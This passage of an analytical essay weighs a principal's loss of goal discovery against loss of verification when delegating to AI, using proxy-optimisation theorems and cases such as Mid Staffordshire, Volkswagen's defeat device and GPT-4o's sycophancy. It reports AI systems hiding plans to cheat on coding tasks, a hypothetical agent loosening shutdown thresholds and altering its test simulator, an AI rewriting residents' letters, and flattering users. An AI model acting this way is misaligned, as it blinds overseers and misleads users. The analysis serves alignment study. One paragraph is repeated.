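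Such an AI could also destroy goal discovery, for instance by rewriting the letters before the councillors read them. Using other AIs to check it may not help. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when the systems share the same blind spots. Training against bad behaviour can also make it harder to see, as with the system described by Song and colleagues, which learned to disguise its plans to cheat on programming tasks.

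This objection is correct about total risk. Anyone who thinks an AI might be deceiving them should worry about verification first, and the four premises are consistent with this. The claim is only that, for a principal who improves a goal round by round, losing goal discovery damages that process more than losing verification does.

The concession also fits the argument, because the council is unlikely to follow a rule such as "don't deceive the council" for a year and then regret it. Since the goal is sound, the only remaining question is whether the AI is meeting it.

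### Goals that are right the first time

Many other goals need no discovery. Nobody who reads Alpöge's proof will realise that they wanted a different hypothesis proved. Keeping a program from writing outside its own part of the memory is another such goal, as is following the data-protection rules in Weber's grading system. If a goal has a 2% chance of being wrong and delivery fails 20% of the time, a bad result raises the chance that the goal was wrong to only 9%. The principal should then blame the AI, and would lose little by never getting evidence about the goal.

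These cases fall outside the claim, which concerns goals that people expect to revise. It is less clear how many other goals fall outside it, because goals can look simpler than they are. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. In *Formal Conjectures*, contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't express what was intended. Repeated attempts to write Erdős Problem 978 in Lean showed that the original question was missing several conditions.

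These examples mostly show that goals are hard to word. Over 80% of the errors in *Formal Conjectures* arose when someone mistranslated a clear statement, and the mathematicians' intentions were fine. Such errors are a problem for verification more than for goal discovery.

The Riemann proof is a better example of how much a simple goal can leave out. Kontorovich told Associated Press that a mathematician who has worked through a proof normally gains a deep understanding of why the result is true. Martin Bridson, president of the institute that offers a prize for the problem, expected that getting from the announcement to real understanding would be long and difficult. Mathematicians wanted a proof partly as a route to understanding, and until AI they had little reason to think they could get the proof without the understanding. The goal was still worth achieving, but the result showed them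 that it had been partly a proxy for understanding.

### Written criteria that are hard to check

A clear criterion can still be hard to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which examines scientific research done largely by AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Finding a subtle error in how an agent ran an experiment takes the same expertise as running it. For example, a principal who doesn't know statistics can't tell whether an agent met the criterion "use the right statistical method", and may not know whom to trust to check.

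Catalini and colleagues centre their theory on the claim that verification is becoming the scarce resource in the economy. They argue that the cost of getting AI to do something falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the work depends on human time and experience, which don't grow in the same way. If they are right, a principal who loses the ability to verify work won't easily replace it.

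Even formal proof guarantees less than the mathematics suggests. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "verified". Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that software is much messier than mathematics, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

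Checking whether a formal specification matches a plainly written requirement is also an unsolved problem, even though both are written down. Amster and colleagues showed a language model both and asked whether they matched. Its score, the average of the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of bad ones it caught, was between 80% and 84%, depending on the formal language. A model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification that follows as sorting. Scores rose to between 88% and 93% when one model translated the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement and another compared the two English versions.

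The second premise therefore has to be weaker. A principal can't always delegate checking against a written criterion, but that is usually easier to delegate than judging the goal. The principal can pay to replace an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise with one who has it, but even an expert in traffic engineering can't work out from that expertise what residents would give up for a quiet street.

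The disagreement with Catalini and colleagues is also partly about the word "verification", which they use for checking an agent's actions but also for validating outcomes and vouching for what the work means. So part of the scarcity they describe is of people who can judge whether the work was worth doing. The hardest thing to get is also not always the worst thing to lose. An expert's audit might take a month and cost a fortune while residents' letters arrive unasked, but the council could still be worse off losing the letters than losing the audit.

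Some methods help with both problems. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which different versions of an AI's program would behave differently, then asks the user which behaviour is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. Answering the questions made the developers decide what they wanted and gave them a criterion to check the code against.

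### When the ranking holds and when it reverses

The harm from each loss depends on how likely the error is, how much harm it does per round, and how many rounds pass before anyone notices. Suppose the council plans ten rounds, each kind of error has a probability of 0.2, as before, and either one does one unit of harm per round. Without goal discovery, a wrong goal lasts all ten rounds, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Without verification, a failed delivery lasts until the council learns of it from the residents' letters. If that takes two rounds, the expected harm is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units.

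Losing goal discovery is the worse loss in this example because the council has many rounds ahead and can change the goal between them. There is also a real chance that the goal is wrong in a way that only results will show, not interviews or a trial run. The AI usually delivers, the people affected can tell when it doesn't, and the council can repair the harm from any single round.

The ranking can reverse if those conditions change. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden failure that does 10,000 units of harm adds 10 units to the expected harm from losing verification, which is more than the harm from the wrong goal over all ten rounds. So a principal can put verification first without thinking that a deceptive AI is likely.

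Losing verification is also the worse loss when people can't notice the failure themselves. If a water company tells an AI to keep lead below the legal limit, residents can't taste whether it has done so, and a false report could stand for years. Few residents would ever discover that keeping lead low was the wrong goal.

Goal discovery is also less useful when there will be no later attempt to apply it to. If the council has an AI plan the demolition of a bridge, checking the explosives beforehand could save lives, but learning afterwards that people loved the bridge won't bring it back. And if the AI fails most of the time, the council should check whether it delivered before drawing any conclusions about the goal.

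A principal may need to rank the two losses differently for different parts of the same job. The council can find out over several rounds how much traffic a residential street should carry, as long as it keeps hearing from the street's residents. It already knows what it wants from the signals that let ambulances through to the hospital, but it needs to know that they work.

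## A mathematical model of an incomplete goal with and without correction

The ten-round calculation assumed that a wrong goal does the same harm in every round, but the council's target would probably do harm only in later rounds. At first the AI could save minutes by retiming signals, which nobody would mind. It would affect the quiet streets and the bus stops only after the easy savings ran out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a goal that can help at first and do harm later, and shows when a principal can prevent the harm by watching the state of the world and changing the goal.

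### Leaving something out

The person in the model cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises, so the council would have to measure punctuality instead of delays. The model represents limited resources with a cost function, c(s), that also rises with every attribute. Only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

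The person can't change the world herself and can't describe all L attributes to the AI, so she gives it a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of them. The AI then gradually changes the world, staying within the possible states, to maximize the proxy.

Theorem 1 describes where this leads. If the changes settle into a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k.

To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The AI could lower it a little without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the supposed final state wasn't the best the AI could do.

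An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster. If the law already caps street noise at a tolerable level, residents can live with the floor. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm. It requires that for every number u, the set

{s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up with a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If so, then for any u, any proxy that leaves something out and any unmentioned attribute k, there is a level B such that

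if bₖ < B, optimising the proxy eventually brings U(s) down to u or lower.

If a neglected attribute can fall far enough, the AI will do at least as much damage as any bad outcome someone names, whichever attributes the person chose and whatever route the AI takes. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a route along which the AI maximises the proxy while utility keeps returning to u or better.

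### A recommendation feed with the right goal at the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The letter A no longer stands for the underlying aim here. Utility is the sum of the four:

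U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The limit on the squares represents users' finite attention and finite screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the AI to maximise A + B. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, utility rose, levelled off and then fell. They tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually did harm.

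The numbers below are invented, but they follow the same formulas. The feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), so it is varied and friendly but earns almost nothing. No attribute can go below 0. The AI raises A and B together, lowers C and D equally, and always uses the whole budget of 100.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
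| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the AI raises utility by trading diversity and well-being, which the feed has plenty of, for revenue and engagement, which it has very little of. Utility reaches 20, the most the budget allows, at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, following the same instruction lowers utility. The last step is the worst trade, because it uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy from 14 to 14.1.

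An auditor who checked delivery would report progress in every row of the table, and her best report would come at the end, when utility is lowest. A + B was the best pair to name on the first day and became the wrong pair because the AI succeeded, so the designers couldn't blame careless wording.

Suppose a weaker AI stalls at A = B = 4. It fails the check because its proxy score is 8 when 14.1 was possible, but it leaves the designers with a utility of 19.7. Full delivery leaves them with 14.1, which is less than the 16 they had before they switched the AI on, so even an AI that did nothing and lied about it would have served them better. This depends on the goal being incomplete. If the designers had been able to name all four attributes and weigh them correctly, any shortfall in delivery would have lowered their utility.

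### How bad it can get

The loss in the table is fairly small, from 16 to 14.1, because C and D stop at 0. Theorem 2 guarantees unlimited harm only when a floor is low enough. The feed example can't show unlimited harm because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example of an incomplete goal. Someone cares about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and values their sum, but the proxy counts only happiness. The possible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below 0. An AI that optimises the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the person started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they started at (2, 2). "The lower bound rescues us," Neth writes. If beauty could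 fall to −10, the AI would gain less than a tenth of a point of happiness by taking it there, and the total would drop to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, it would drop to about −95.7.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If every state has a utility of at least −50, for example, the set in the theorem extends without limit in the direction of lower attributes. Theorem 2 then doesn't apply, but optimising a proxy could still make people worse off. To cover such cases, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started.

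Actual Balance is more plausible than compactness for something like a city, where residents might well prefer the present to any future without quiet streets. It is also stricter than necessary. The feed violates it, because a feed with no diversity could be worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16, if the other three attributes shared the budget equally. The designers still end up worse off, because the AI drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

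Naming every attribute wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates. In its example, a restaurant's AI correctly tracks both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but can still sacrifice satisfaction entirely for more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind will lead to an outcome as bad as the worst state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose the feed's designers name all four attributes but give A and B ten times the weight of C and D. The AI then settles at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), worth 15.5, which is again below the starting value. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not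 that training is likely to produce them.

A very small error in a proxy's weights can keep an AI from reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward both a goal and a step towards it. In its main example, the proxy's only error is that it gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An AI can then score best by staying at the intermediate step forever, because after reaching the goal it must go through a long period with little reward.

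In the main example, the proxy's only error is that it gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An AI can then score best by staying at the intermediate step forever, because reaching the goal commits it to a long period in which it earns little.

### Watching the state and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene. At regular intervals she sees the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. To choose well, she needs to know which attributes matter most at the moment, which they call sensitivity:

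sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ).

The first term is how much utility rises when attribute i rises slightly, and the second is how much of the budget that increase uses. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained per unit of resources. In the feed it is 1/(2sᵢ), so an attribute matters more when there is less of it. At the start, A and B have a sensitivity of 0.5, while C and D have about 0.07, so moving resources from diversity to revenue gains roughly seven times as much utility as it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Once A and B reach 6, their sensitivity has fallen to 0.08 and that of C and D has risen to 0.13, so the same move loses utility.

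Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the proxy values them as she does, given the present level of everything else. If the AI wastes nothing, any change that raises the proxy also raises her true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the present one. The proof assumes diminishing returns and requires a clear gap between the sensitivities of the named attributes and those of the rest.

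The guarantee is only local, so the person has to keep renewing it. Under Proposition 4, she can keep making improvements as long as the AI's speed multiplied by the time between her interventions is small enough to keep the state within the region where the current proxy is valid. The feed's designers would leave A + B in place until the state neared (5, 5, 5, 5) and then switch the AI off, finishing with 20 instead of 14.1.

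This method doesn't always reach the best state. Suppose the feed is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), worth 19.2, and the designers can name only two attributes. They would like the AI to take resources from well-being, which is plentiful. But if they name revenue and engagement, the AI might instead take resources from diversity, which is just as scarce as the two they named. The method can therefore no longer guarantee an improvement, although a state worth 20 is still possible.

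One remedy is to stop the AI from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, by Proposition 2. But this restriction alone can leave the AI with no way to raise the proxy. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and no rearrangement of the other 2 would raise A + B.

Proposition 5 combines the restriction with regular updates. At each update, the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI keeps the others unchanged. The designers could first name revenue and diversity, which the AI would even out at 5 each, raising utility from 16 to 18. They could then name engagement and well-being and reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best possible state, but they acknowledge that both the restriction and the updates would be hard to build.

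### What the rescue assumes

The designers can make these corrections only if they see the attributes they left out of the goal. They also need to know how much each one matters, which changes as the AI works. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure such things, and that someone who could measure them all might not need a proxy.

The objection is strong against the exact procedure, which needs numbers, but weaker against the general idea, because the councillor on the noisy street could tell that it had become louder without measuring the noise.

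Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The principal only has to know whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops the AI when they get worse. In the feed, this would work almost perfectly if the designers noticed the downturn at once. If they noticed only when A and B had reached 7, utility would be back at its starting value of 16. Neth adds that things may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a natural disaster.

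The proxy, A + B, rises smoothly through 10, so its value doesn't reveal that 10 is the turning point. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't locate such a point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They draw on earlier results in which further optimisation keeps helping if the highest proxy scores mostly reflect real success, but becomes useless or harmful if those scores mostly reflect the proxy's errors. Maier and colleagues think harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, though the earlier results cover only particular families of probability distributions.

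The AI must also act slowly compared with the updates. If it took the feed from the first row of the table to the last between two of the designers' checks, they would see everything they needed to, but too late. The designers must also still be able to change the goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the AI must not hinder this.

Finally, the AI must waste nothing. Proposition 3 covers an AI that might behave in the worst way its proxy allows, such as destroying a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. In the feed, it might go from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (1.001, 1, 0, 0), which raises the proxy from 2 to 2.001 but lowers utility from 16 to about 2. The best result the designers can guarantee with such an AI is no gain, which they get by switching it off immediately.

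So even a principal who is free to revise the goal has to check the AI's conduct. Besides confirming that A + B went up, the designers would need to check that whatever the AI took from diversity and well-being went into revenue and engagement. They could detect the wasteful case because the squares add up to about 2 out of 100.

This limits how far the model supports the claim that losing goal discovery is worse than losing verification. As the table shows, a fixed goal can ruin a principal even when the AI delivers on it perfectly. But the principal who escapes ruin in the model sees the entire state, including A and B, and so can also verify what the AI delivered. Without reliable revenue figures, the designers couldn't work out revenue's sensitivity or tell when to stop pursuing it.

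The person's utility function also never changes. She learns which attributes are scarce, but never that she was wrong to care about one of them. Everything that happens to her is consistent with Hume's view of reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about one's own preferences to future work and point to the assistive bandit, a model of a person who is still learning what they like.

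### How much a fixed goal would have to contain

If revising the goal is so hard, a principal might prefer to write a better one at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information such a goal would need. They consider goals that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The principal specifies the goal once, and a very capable AI then learns how its environment works and does whatever scores best.

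Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information, I, that the stated goal must contain about what the designer really wants:

I ≥ (1/α) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the lowest average value that counts as safe. When a capable AI pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes, q is the average value of the result plus half its standard deviation. The number α measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues take the chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and α is the highest of these averages.

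The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/α is there because the chosen outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to contain fallbacks. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the AI goes through about a million entries before it finds one it can achieve.

As a hypothetical example, let v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and α = 0.000001. The bracketed term equals 2.33 bits, so the goal must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information about the designer's wishes. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text, which is long for an instruction but possible.

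Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind. For an AI that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the entire record of future requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a goal might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for the bracket to reach even one terabyte with v = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The formula is proved, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

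Theorem 1 also assumes that the value of each outcome is unrelated to the value of every other, so learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. But people's preferences about different outcomes are related. A council that hates lorries on one residential street will probably hate them on the next.

Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. The AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that α now measures how attainable a group is. They argue that generalising may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable, and in the extreme case a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member. But generalising helps most when one outcome is out of reach and a similar one isn't, and the extreme case leaves that out. If the AI could reach some member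 of a group one time in ten, the minimum in the invented case would fall to about 23 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that 23 bits are enough, but it wouldn't prove it.

### Harm that grows with competence

In the same model, an AI that knows nothing about its environment is fairly safe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. A highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal, however, could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

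The main example is a software agent that works for an electricity company. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests, might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the thresholds that trigger them. It might then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent would score well on both measures, but the company would be at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Its managers would have refused this plan if they had known about it, so the fault is in how they stated the goal. The agent would also have damaged their means of verification by altering the simulator.

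Cross and colleagues use a railway example to quantify the effect of competence. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The AI's values match theirs on the first three, but it values the crash at 1. Setting the switches at random would give an average value of 0.5 for people, while an AI that reliably gets what it values most would crash the trains every time, giving a value of 0.

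An AI can cause this harm without being hostile. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, so the proxy's quality matters more as capability grows. In the feed example, the AI was useful when it could get no further than A = B = 4 but harmful when it could reach 7.07.

Not every harm of this kind is a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, compares an AI's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people only slightly worse off by this comparison. To measure how much worse, the paper uses a second reference point, the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. The closer the AI brings people to that point, the more it has undone of what earlier generations achieved. The feed that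 ends at 14.1 has done harm by the first comparison, since the designers would have had 16 without the AI.

If competence is the danger, one response is to limit it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some goal within that limit, and some level of optimisation, at which the AI does better than an uninformed one. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem requires that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand differ in value. It doesn't give the designer a way to find a suitable level of optimisation, and an AI held to that level may be much less useful than a stronger one.

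Marklund and colleagues would rather reduce the risk without giving up capability, and suggest updating the goal continually. The designer could react to what the AI does, and the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. This might greatly reduce the information needed, since a designer who judges outcomes as they come up doesn't have to list a million fallbacks in advance. But their theorems cover only fixed goals and don't establish when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe. The electricity company could forbid changes to the shutdown thresholds as soon as an engineer noticed one, but if it learned of the change from a blackout, the new rule could only prevent later blackouts.

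## Cases where a target was met but wrong, and where it was faked

The harm from a wrong goal or a false report depends largely on how long people take to notice it. That time can't be derived from a theorem, but three well-documented cases give some idea of it. An English hospital trust pursued financial and waiting-time targets while many of its patients went without basic care. Volkswagen faked compliance with a sensible limit on exhaust gases. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had rated well, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. Only the last case involves an AI, but in each one somebody set a goal, others worked towards it, and the usual checks went well enough for the work to continue.

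The cases are easy to study because they became scandals. Wrong goals that nobody noticed and frauds that nobody caught would have left no inquiries, so the cases can illustrate the claim about goal discovery but can't measure how often it holds.

### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, part of England's National Health Service, ran two hospitals for about 320,000 people in and around Stafford. From 2004, the Department of Health expected hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of accident and emergency patients within four hours. In 2006/07 the trust's board set its own target of saving £10 million, about 8% of turnover. It also wanted foundation status, which frees a trust from central government control and lets it keep surpluses.

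The trust declared a surplus for 2006/07 and became a foundation trust in February 2008. Its record on waiting times was less consistent. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), the board was told in March 2007 that the trust could not possibly meet the four-hour target for the year, and in April that it had met it. The Commission's ratings for that year were "fully met" for core standards but "weak" for newer national targets. Its rating for the next year, published in October 2008, was "good" for both quality and use of resources. That rating relied largely on the trust's own assessment and came out just as the Commission's investigators were finishing their work at the hospital.

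Those investigators had found an emergency department with 37.5 funded nursing posts, though an outside adviser thought it needed 54.9. Receptionists with no clinical training decided which patients looked urgent. Managers asked one doctor to see patients with minor ailments while he was treating a heart attack. He refused, but worried that a junior colleague would have obeyed. Staff moved patients into a side area to "stop the clock", often with no nurse there to watch them. The investigators plotted how long patients spent in the department and found a surge of departures in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

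This part of the case is mostly specification gaming. Staff generally supported the target's aim, and the Department of Health had warned in its guidance that the target must not jeopardise care. Any official who had seen a sick patient left in an unstaffed room would have objected.

Some of the waiting times at Mid Staffordshire were also falsified, so it is not a pure example of a target that was met but wrong. A nurse told Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), that when she reported patients who had waited too long, a senior colleague told her to "just lie about it". She refused, though she admitted that she would change a time by five or ten minutes. Francis found her convincing, but the trust never gave him the report of the outside investigator who had looked into her allegations.

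The savings are a better example. Nobody faked the surplus, and an auditor checking the accounts against the target would have had no reason to object to the goal. But the trust achieved the surplus by cutting more than 150 posts, including many nursing posts, when its staffing was already comparatively low. A new director of nursing saw in December 2006 that the workforce needed a review. The review took until March 2008 and showed that the trust had been short of nurses before the cuts.

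On the wards, patients rang for help and nobody came. Staff left some of them in soiled sheets for hours, and put meals out of reach and took them away untouched. Like the council's target in the lorry case, the board's financial target left out something its setters said they cared about. The board had always maintained that safety came first, but the easiest way to meet the target was to make care less safe.

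### Families and death rates

Staff were among the first to raise the alarm, and had recorded a staffing shortage in the emergency department's risk register as early as 2002. Nurses and doctors filed incident reports about unsafe staffing, but one doctor called the reporting system a "black hole" because nothing came back. Patients and relatives complained about unanswered bells and missed meals. By the time these complaints reached the board, managers had grouped them under headings such as "communication" and "quality of care", and the detail that patients were going hungry was lost. Argyris had described reports losing detail in this way as they moved up an organisation in 1982.

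The death rates were harder to dismiss. A research unit at Imperial College London, known as Dr Foster, compared the deaths in each English hospital with the number expected from its patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. In April 2007, it published a score of 127 for the trust for 2005/06, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. The trust put much of its effort into checking whether clerks had recorded patients' conditions wrongly. That explanation was plausible, since the trust's records were poor and such alerts often come from bad data.

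But more alerts followed, for a total of 11. The Healthcare Commission then analysed adult emergency admissions itself and got annual scores between 127 and 145, with less than a 5% probability that they were due to chance. It found no such excess among patients who came in for planned treatment.

Meanwhile Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in Stafford Hospital, wrote to a local newspaper in December 2007 and founded a campaign group called Cure the NHS. The Healthcare Commission decided to investigate in 2008, citing the trust's thin answers about its death rates and the concerns of local people. Of the 103 patients and relatives who then contacted the investigators, 99 were critical. The investigators accepted that these people were not a representative sample, and checked what they heard against case notes, interviews and their own observations.

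The figures and the families' accounts made up for each other's weaknesses. Families could report that nobody was answering the bells, which a score of 127 doesn't reveal, but they couldn't tell from one bedside whether the same thing was happening on every ward. Neither source was enough to establish how many people died needlessly. Francis consulted two independent experts and concluded that nobody could safely infer any number of avoidable deaths from the statistics, although a figure of up to 1,200 had circulated in public. He thought the statistics did warrant a serious investigation of the care, and that the trust had been wrong to blame its record-keeping.

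The board approved the staff cuts in 2006 and Dr Foster published its score in 2007, but the investigators' report did not come out until March 2009. In the meantime, the error affected later decisions, as the argument about goal refinement predicts. The board reorganised the wards around fewer nurses and used its improved finances to apply for foundation status. Once it had that status, it stopped meeting in public, which gave outsiders fewer chances to object.

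Several directors told Francis that they had not known how bad things were. One described a meeting with Bailey and other campaigners as the most harrowing experience of his life. But Francis found that those in charge had known about many of the problems for a long time. The board mainly lacked the will to look at the evidence it had, and more letters might have gone into the same categories as the old ones. A principal can therefore lose the ability to discover that its goal is wrong because it stops listening, even when people are still complaining.

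Monitor, which regulated foundation trusts, installed an interim chair on 3 March 2009 and directed the trust to appoint an interim chief executive. By then the trust had gained 46 nurses and 51 healthcare support workers since January 2008, increased its matrons from three to 12, and closed the unstaffed side area. Francis's first recommendation was to change the goal by making high-quality care for every patient the trust's visible first priority. The regulator's follow-up, *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), found considerable progress in most areas and work remaining in others.

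Francis then chaired a second, public inquiry into why outside bodies had missed the problem for so long. In its 2013 report, he made 290 recommendations. One of the causes he listed was that the methods of measuring compliance did not focus on how a service affected its patients. The regulators had been verifying compliance, but they had mostly been checking the wrong things.

### Volkswagen

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form fine particles and ozone. Under United States rules, the Volkswagen diesels sold from the 2009 model year could emit no more than 0.07 grams of these gases per mile over their useful life. This was a sound goal, and nothing that happened later showed otherwise. Regulators tested compliance by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, and the Volkswagens passed.

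The US Environmental Protection Agency explained how Volkswagen's cars had passed emissions tests in a notice to the company dated 18 September 2015. Volkswagen had installed software that detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car ran its emission controls in full. On the road it switched to other settings, and its nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

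The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had meanwhile hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving, using portable instruments. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while another manufacturer's car mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December to fix them. California's regulators tested repaired cars the following May and found little improvement. They refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

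The engineers tested the cars against the existing limit, so they didn't need to judge whether 0.07 was the right number. They did the same job as the foreign auditor who checks the council's average, except that they took their own measurements instead of relying on the company's.

Volkswagen's fraud lasted about seven years from the first sales, which counts against the premise that a principal who can no longer verify a result at least knows that it is in doubt. American regulators could no longer verify the cars' emissions, but they had passing test results. The public could not correct them the way residents can correct a false report about traffic. As with lead in drinking water, the harm was hard to notice or trace, since a driver could own one of these cars for years without noticing the nitrogen oxides, and nobody with asthma could link an attack to a particular make of car.

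The fraud also caused early deaths. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. It also estimated that bringing all the cars into compliance by the end of 2016 would avoid about 130 more. These figures come from models of air pollution and its health effects, so nobody can identify the individuals who died. They cover fewer than half a million of the roughly 11 million cars that Volkswagen had fitted with the software worldwide. *Public Health Impacts of Excess NOx Emissions from Volkswagen Diesel Passenger Vehicles in Germany* (Chossière et al., 2017) estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the 2.6 million cars sold in Germany alone.

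In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, much of it on buying back or modifying cars. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and accepted a further $4.3 billion in penalties. The Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it would add tests under conditions that could be expected in normal driving, and the European Union introduced a road test in 2017. These changes all concerned the cars or the checks, and the scandal gave nobody a reason to rethink the emissions limit itself.

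### GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025). Users soon found that the updated model praised almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Users, AI experts and former executives complained.

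OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains models like this one on several reward signals at once, and the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

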